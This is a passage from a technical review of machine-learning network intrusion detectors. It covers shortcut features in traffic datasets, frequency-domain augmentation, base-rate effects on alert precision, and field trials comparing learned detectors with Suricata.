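In the Heartbleed case, the next recording would include attacks that close the connection, attacks that leave it open, and some long benign connections. The time between packets would then no longer identify the attack on its own, but the model could still use it. Keeping the feature has an advantage over deleting it when it provides real evidence in combination with other features.

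Each round of recording fixes only the shortcuts that somebody has noticed and can remove. Changing a flood tool's packet size takes one setting, but varying the cameras' operating systems means buying different cameras. A model like nPrintML, which has thousands of features and many substitutes for each one, could require a long series of recordings.

Unlabelled traffic is easier to collect in large amounts than labelled traffic, so developers of network foundation models train on it before adapting a model to a specific task. Beltiukov, Guthula and colleagues (2025) examined four of these models in *Demystifying Network Foundation Models*. In one test, they replaced chosen header fields throughout a dataset and measured how much each model's internal representation of each flow changed. The models were sensitive to different fields, and they depended on packet contents, which are often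 encrypted or missing in practice. Beltiukov and colleagues warn that such models can still do well on a task by using shortcuts in its dataset. Their test can reveal that a model depends on a field, but an engineer still has to judge whether the model should depend on it.

### Altering the recorded traffic

Augmentation adds copies of the training examples with the accidental details varied, to keep a model from relying on them. This takes much less work than recording the traffic again.

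*Frequency-Domain Mixing Data Augmentation for Malicious Traffic Detection* (Yan, Lang and Li, 2026) first looks for details that a model could use as shortcuts in two datasets. In the botnet traffic of CIC-IDS2017, flagging every flow with three consecutive packets of 60, 182 and 60 bytes caught 88.57% of the malicious flows with a precision of 93.34%. A single lost packet would break the pattern. In a dataset of encrypted DNS traffic, malicious flows from one tool had a TCP window of 501, a value that most benign flows never had. Wireshark also gave the benign and malicious recordings different link-layer labels, because the dataset's makers had captured them in different ways.

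LUCID, the neural network for detecting floods, uses the TCP window, the protocol labels and the time since the first packet. In a test by Yan and colleagues, it had an F1 of 94.89% and a false-positive rate of 0.53%. When they perturbed or removed these features, F1 fell below 50% and the false-positive rate rose above 1%.

The drop shows that LUCID depended on these features, but scrambling legitimate features would also make a detector fail. The better reason to call the protocol labels a shortcut is that they come from the capture method. Time since the first packet is less clearly a shortcut, because a long connection can be part of how an attack works.

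As a remedy, Yan and colleagues treat the packet sizes in a flow, or the gaps between packets, as a signal. A Fourier transform splits the signal into low frequencies, which describe the overall trend, and high frequencies, which describe quick changes. They then mix two flows by combining the low frequencies of one with the high frequencies of the other.

In a flow of two packets, the low-frequency part is the average packet size. A flow with packets of 60 and 180 bytes has an average of 120 and deviations of −60 and +60. A second flow, with packets of 500 and 540 bytes, has deviations of −20 and +20. Combining the first flow's average with the second flow's deviations gives packets of 100 and 140 bytes. Neither flow's original packet sizes remain, so a model can't memorise them.

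The improved version first simulates real network disturbances, then applies the transform to short stretches of the flow. It also labels mixtures of benign and malicious traffic with a value between the two. Yan and colleagues report that this version improved detection across several network environments and outperformed other kinds of augmentation. In a preliminary test, models trained on the lower half of the frequencies did about as well on unfamiliar traffic as models trained on all of them, and better than models trained on the upper half.

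Some shortcuts are also low-frequency. If every packet in a flood has 542 bytes, mixing in deviations of −20 and +20 gives packets of 522 and 562 bytes, but the average is still 542. Duplicating or reordering the original packets wouldn't change their size. Mixing should therefore break up a pattern like 60, 182, 60 well but be much less useful against a constant packet size or TCP window. Varying those would require changing the tool's settings or rewriting the values across whole flows.

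### A practical order of checks

Roy and Minu end their study with a checklist of four points. Researchers should hold out whole captures or devices, remove host identifiers and absolute timestamps, repeat the experiments with several random seeds and types of model, and report recall for each attack. With the other procedures added, a sensible order is:

1. Plot the labels against time and list which machines attacked, which were victims and which sent benign traffic. This can expose a leaking date or address before anyone trains a model.
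2. Train a model on each feature alone, with several thresholds allowed, while the timestamps and addresses are still in the table. Test each model on the other attack types too. Look at the packets behind any score that seems too good.
3. Split the data by capture, and by device where the testbed has enough of them. Check that both sides contain attacks and benign traffic from overlapping periods.
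4. Remove addresses, connection numbers, raw ports and absolute times, along with values such as checksums that depend on them. Retrain the model and compare the results, keeping useful counts such as the number of different ports contacted.
5. Repeat the test with several seeds and at least one tree model and one neural network. Publish every run, with recall for each attack and the false-positive rate. An average can hide one very poor run, as it did for Roy and Minu's neural network.
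6. Extract a small tree or calculate SHAP values. Change the settings behind the most important features, record the attack again and see whether the detector still works.
7. Test the detector on another network, with that network's own benign traffic and attacks from different tools.

A team can do the first two steps before it has a finished detector, which can save a lot of work. The last two take the most effort because they require new traffic. A team that can't do both should probably start with the sixth, since a failure is easier to explain when one setting has changed than when the whole network has.

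### Shortcuts that can pass every check

A fixed trace of a widely used attack tool can still go undetected as a shortcut. For example, hping3 sends 40-byte SYN packets without the usual TCP options, and their size is the same in every capture, whatever the recording date or the attacker's address. A model trained on packet size alone would score high, but so would one trained on half-open connections, which are a legitimate sign of a flood. A rule based on packet size fails to detect password guessing, but a legitimate flood feature would fail too. Recall for floods is high with any seed and any type of model, so changing these doesn't expose the shortcut either.

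The sixth step catches this only if the researchers think to change the packet's options. If they vary only the flood's speed and target, the size stays at 40 bytes. The seventh step catches it only if the other laboratory's tool builds its packets differently, and two tools with different names can both leave out the options.

Similar benign traffic can hide a shortcut in the same way. For example, a packet-rate threshold can pass if neither testbed has a camera. Two features that look harmless alone may also identify the attack tool when combined. One-feature models can't detect this, and a small tree may leave out the branch that combines the two features.

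Researchers can expose the hping3 rule by sending the same flood with the TCP options that an ordinary operating system includes. The packets grow from 40 to about 60 bytes, but the server's list still fills with half-open connections, so a detector that has learned how the attack works should still raise an alarm.

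## What a test score says about a detector in use

Even a detector that recognises a SYN flood by its half-open connections is of little use if nearly all its alarms are false. The share of false alarms rises as attacks become rarer, and attacks are usually much rarer on a real network than in test data.

### The share of alerts that are real

Let $\pi$ be the share of flows that are malicious. Out of $N$ flows, a detector raises $N \times \pi \times \text{recall}$ correct alerts and $N \times (1-\pi) \times \text{FPR}$ false ones. The share of alerts that are real is therefore

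$$P(\text{attack} \mid \text{alert}) = \frac{\pi \times \text{recall}}{\pi \times \text{recall} + (1-\pi) \times \text{FPR}}.$$

A detector's precision at a given frequency of attacks is the share of its alerts that are real attacks. Axelsson (2000) derived it from Bayes' theorem in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*.

Suppose a detector has a recall of 99% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, and one flow in 100,000 is malicious. Ten million flows then include 100 malicious ones, and the detector catches 99 of them. It also flags 0.1% of the 9,999,900 benign flows, or about 10,000. The share of real alerts is

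$$\frac{99}{99 + 10{,}000} \approx 0.0098,$$

or about 1%. Raising recall to 100% would add one correct alert and change almost nothing. A false-positive rate ten times lower would raise the share to 9%. For half the alerts to be real, the false-positive rate has to be about as low as the share of malicious flows.

The table shows the share of real alerts for a detector with 99% recall.

| Malicious flows | FPR of 1% | FPR of 0.1% | FPR of 0.001% |
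|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 99.0% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 50.0% | 90.9% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9.0% | 49.8% | 99.0% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 49.7% |

Axelsson imagined a site with a few dozen workstations that produces a million log records a day and has two intrusions a day, each affecting ten records. One record in 50,000 would then belong to an attack. Even a detector that caught every intrusion could flag only one in 100,000 harmless records for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. If it flagged one in 1,000 harmless records, only about 2% of its alarms would be real.

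He expected the person on duty to learn to ignore such a system. There were no experiments on this in computer security at the time, so he relied on studies of operators in places such as power stations and paper mills. Those studies suggested that most people lose faith in an alarm by the time half its warnings are false. The figure of two intrusions a day was also a guess, but the formula works for any frequency. El Mahdaouy and colleagues wrote in 2026 that the problem persists in deep-learning detectors.

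### How test data hide the false alarms

On a test set with equal numbers of attacks and benign flows, the detector in the example would have a precision of 99.9% and an F1 of 99.4%. A ROC curve doesn't show the problem either, because recall and the false-positive rate are each calculated within one class. In an example by Arp and colleagues, which uses artificial data with a class ratio of 1 to 100, the ROC curve looks excellent but the precision is too low for many security uses.

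Datasets that consist mostly of floods inflate scores even more. *A Deployment-Oriented and Resource-Efficient Hybrid Neural-Symbolic Framework for Explainable DDoS Detection* (Alemayehu, Ghanem and colleagues, 2026) evaluates a flood detector that combines a small neural network with a short decision tree. One of the test sets, from *CICIoT2023*, had 457,010 attack examples and 12,019 benign ones, so flagging everything as an attack would give an F1 of 98.7%. The detector's F1 was 99.81%, and 99.97% of its alerts were real attacks.

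The detector flagged 119 benign examples as attacks, a false-positive rate of about 1%. Alemayehu and colleagues calculate that if one flow in 1,000 belonged to an attack, only 9% of the alerts would be real. A stricter alarm threshold would raise that to 44%, while the share of missed attacks would rise only from 0.35% to 0.50%. They found that the threshold mattered far more than the model.

The 9% is a rough figure. The test examples overlap, so they contain less information than the same number of independent examples would, and the 95% interval for the false-positive rate runs from 0.42% to 1.74%. Across that range, between 5% and 19% of alerts would be real. The 9% may also be too optimistic, because the tree's main attack rules for this dataset use IAT, the feature that seems to contain the recording date. Alemayehu and colleagues call it a probable artefact.

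A test set with 12,019 benign examples is also too small to show that a detector's false-alarm rate is low enough when attacks are rare. In the example with one malicious flow in 100,000, half the alerts are real at a false-alarm rate of 0.001%. A single false alarm in the test set would be a rate of 0.008%, eight times that. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.001%, a researcher would need about 300,000 independent benign examples with no false alarms.

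Floods can distort the score on a working network too. Suppose a network carries ten million benign flows in a month and one flood of a million flows. With 99% recall and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the detector raises 990,000 correct alerts and 10,000 false ones, so 99% of its alerts are correct. But the person responding to them has to handle the flood as only one incident, while the false alerts may be thousands of separate ones. Counting incidents therefore measures the workload better, provided that repeated false alarms about one device also count as one.

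### Missed attacks and new false alarms

These calculations assume that recall and the false-positive rate stay the same in use. If a detector relies on a shortcut, both can change.

A detector that relies on a single feature can miss attacks that lack the feature, as the packet-size rule missed the flood in session 3 of IoT-NID. It can also flag benign traffic that has the feature. In the invented flood recording from the section on packet size, the tree flagged every packet between 371 and 871 bytes. If a firmware update added diagnostic data to a thermostat's readings and the packets grew from 152 to 400 bytes, the tree would flag every reading. At one reading a minute, that is 1,440 false alarms a day from one healthy thermostat. A manufacturer may send the update to all its customers in the same week, so the alarms could start in thousands of homes that week.

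An operator could tell the detector to ignore 400-byte packets from thermostats. This would stop the alarms, but an infected thermostat could then send a flood of 400-byte packets unnoticed.

Changes in benign activity can also cause false alarms in detectors that don't rely on an obvious shortcut. *How Far Should We Need to Go* (2026) used industrial data to test detectors that monitor programs and files on a computer instead of network traffic. On one machine, where unknown processes appeared every day, detectors trained on one day of activity raised many false alarms over the following week. For two of the detectors, about half the false alarms came from activities that were in the training data but rare. A longer recording would give a detector more examples of these activities, but it wouldn't cover programs installed after the recording ended.

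An attacker can cause the first kind of failure deliberately. The sender of a packet controls its size, and often its timing and some header fields. If a detector relies on one such value, the attacker may be able to change it and evade detection without weakening the attack. The same failure can happen by accident when a new version of an attack tool has different default settings. The attacker has less freedom to change features that the attack needs, such as the half-open connections in a SYN flood.

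Fixed rules have the same weakness. Axelsson pointed out that once a product is on sale, its makers can't keep the attack patterns it looks for secret, and skilled attackers will vary their methods.

### Why learned detectors saw little use

In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson asked why network operators made so little use of machine-learning intrusion detection despite the large body of research on it. They focused on anomaly detectors, which learn what normal traffic looks like and flag departures from it.

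Intrusion detection was a difficult use of machine learning, partly because mistakes matter more than in a task like recommending books. A customer can ignore a bad recommendation, but a false alarm takes up an analyst's time and a missed attack can do serious damage. Network traffic also varies so much that unusual activity is often harmless. Researchers had few good public datasets for training and testing. People also wanted these detectors to find new attacks, while learning algorithms are generally better at finding more examples of what they have already seen.

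Sommer and Paxson also described a "semantic gap" between what an anomaly detector reports and what the operator needs to know. A detector may report that a camera sent an unusual number of packets, but not whether someone has broken into the camera or its owner has changed the video quality. They advised researchers to choose a narrow task, understand the threat and examine what a detector had learned, but they didn't conclude that machine learning was useless for intrusion detection.

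Fifteen years later, Flood wrote that learned network detectors were still rarely used commercially. He thought this was because organisations doubted that the detectors would stay reliable as networks changed, and because the detectors' decisions were hard to understand.

Security staff give similar but less uniform accounts. For *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 people from security operations centres, the teams that monitor an organisation's systems for attacks, between January 2025 and April 2026. The interviews were mainly about large language models, so they are only indirect evidence about network detectors. The paper's review of earlier research is more relevant. According to that review, some centres already use AI to detect anomalies, but studies of practitioners report low adoption, which they attribute to unreliable alarms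 and the difficulty of testing models well enough for high-security environments.

Thurner and colleagues cite a study by Kokulu and colleagues in which staff were more concerned about organisational problems, such as managers' focus on metrics, than about false alarms. These studies describe organisations that employ people to check alerts. A household with a camera and a few smart bulbs has nobody to do that, so a home detector would probably have to raise far fewer false alarms to be useful.

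### Tests on live and unfamiliar traffic

A small trial at a college in Ho Chi Minh City shows how much a detector's benchmark score can differ from its performance on local traffic. Tang, Huynh and colleagues trained a random forest on UNSW-NB15, a general network dataset (*Passive Hybrid Network-Based Intrusion Detection System (Hybrid-NIDS) Combining Suricata and Random Forest*, 2026). They kept identical feature rows on the same side of the train-test split, and the forest had an F1 of 0.970 on the test data. They then ran the forest alongside Suricata, a free program that uses fixed rules, on a labelled recording from their laboratory.

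| Detector | Attacks found, out of 105 | False alarms, out of 433 benign events |
|---|---|---|
| Suricata | 61 | 97 |
| Random forest | 1 | 0 |
| Alert only if both agree | 1 | 0 |

The forest raised no alerts in five further one-minute attack sessions, in which Suricata's recall averaged 87%. Yet on ordinary traffic from two laptops, four phones and a tablet, the forest flagged 439 of 2,375 flows, or 18%. Those flows were unlabelled, so this isn't a false-positive rate, but probably few of them were attacks.

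Tang and colleagues suspect that the forest failed on their laboratory traffic because its TTL, packet size, connection rate and protocols differ from the benchmark's. Three features related to the TTL, a known shortcut in UNSW-NB15, accounted for a third of the feature importance in a larger version of the forest. Removing them lowered that version's F1 on the benchmark only from 0.971 to 0.968. Tang and colleagues didn't test that version without those features on the laboratory traffic, so we can't tell whether the TTL explains the failure. An alarm threshold that was too high for the new traffic could also explain the missed attacks.

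Suricata's results also need some caution. In one of the short sessions, its precision was 99.9% even though it flagged two-thirds of the benign events. The published rates imply about 500 attack events for each benign one.

*ML Defender (aRGus NDR)* (2026) describes a detector for organisations with little computing power. Its fast first stage had an F1 of 0.9985 on a botnet recording from CTU-13, with two false alarms among 12,077 benign events. Both came from the virtual machine software used in the test. On another traffic recording, the first stage had a false-positive rate of 6.61%, almost 400 times the rate on the botnet recording. A second learned stage reduced the false alarms about 500-fold, which would lower the rate to roughly 0.013%. The second stage may also miss some attacks. On the botnet recording, the first stage found 646 attack events, but the second rated only 12 events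 as high-confidence attacks.

Alemayehu and colleagues had better results when they installed an earlier version of their flood detector on an industrial gateway, a small computer that connects factory equipment to other networks. Without retraining, it caught 98.3 to 99.5% of the flows in five types of flood against industrial and IoT protocols, and 94.4% of those in a slow attack that holds connections open. However, the attacks targeted simulated equipment rather than a working factory.

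In ten runs with mixed traffic, the false-positive rate averaged 0.71% at 340 flows a second. If nearly all the traffic were benign, the detector would raise about 8,700 false alerts an hour.

None of these short tests measures how a detector performs over months of normal use. Research on floods has a similar limitation. *A GAN-Based Framework for Robust DDoS Attack Detection* (2026) notes that earlier studies mostly used fixed, offline test data and that there is little research on using such models in internet providers' networks. Tang and colleagues propose monitoring ordinary traffic for at least one or two days and checking the alerts by hand. That would give a first estimate of the false-positive rate on one network, though it would probably miss monthly backups and firmware updates.

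### A narrow detector alongside fixed rules

The flood detector can still be useful despite 8,700 false alerts an hour, because a flood consists of many flows. At 340 flows a second, a false-positive rate of 0.71% means about 2.4 false alerts a second, while a flood of 340 flows a second would produce more than 300 alerts. An operator could therefore have the system raise an alarm only when it flags at least 50 flows within a second. If false alerts were independent, they would almost never reach that number.

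They aren't fully independent, since a firmware update could make many devices trigger the detector at the same time. The operator would have to choose the number from local traffic and check it again when the network changes. This approach also can't help with attacks that produce only occasional flows, such as the DNS beacons that the Burgos models missed.

A detector with a narrow task can also be easier to understand. In another dataset, the main rule in Alemayehu and colleagues' tree matched large packets of similar size arriving less than about a tenth of a millisecond apart. It covered 21,444 of the 21,547 attack examples and almost nothing else. The rule fits reflection attacks, in which the attacker tricks other servers into sending large replies to the victim. Packet size is reasonable evidence here because large replies make the attack powerful.

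An engineer who reads the rule can also see its limits. The rule doesn't cover SYN floods, which use small packets. It might flag a camera that sends video in bursts of large packets, because the benign traffic in that dataset was mostly short TCP packets. A useful description of the detector would list the kinds of flood it covers, the networks it was tested on, and the number of false alarms per day on each network.

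Arp and colleagues recommend checking whether a method without machine learning would be enough. A limit on half-open connections or packets per second may detect some floods, and it is easier to adjust than a learned detector when someone buys a new camera. A learned detector is worth adding if it catches floods that the limit misses or raises fewer false alarms at the same recall.

Fixed rules remain useful for known malware and malformed packets, and an operator can combine them with a learned detector. Requiring both to flag an attack reduces false alarms, but the system then misses every attack that either one misses. In the college laboratory, this requirement reduced the number of detected attacks from the 61 that Suricata found to one. Accepting an alert from either would have kept all 61, along with Suricata's 97 false alarms. The forest would have added no detections, because Suricata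 had also flagged the only attack the forest found.
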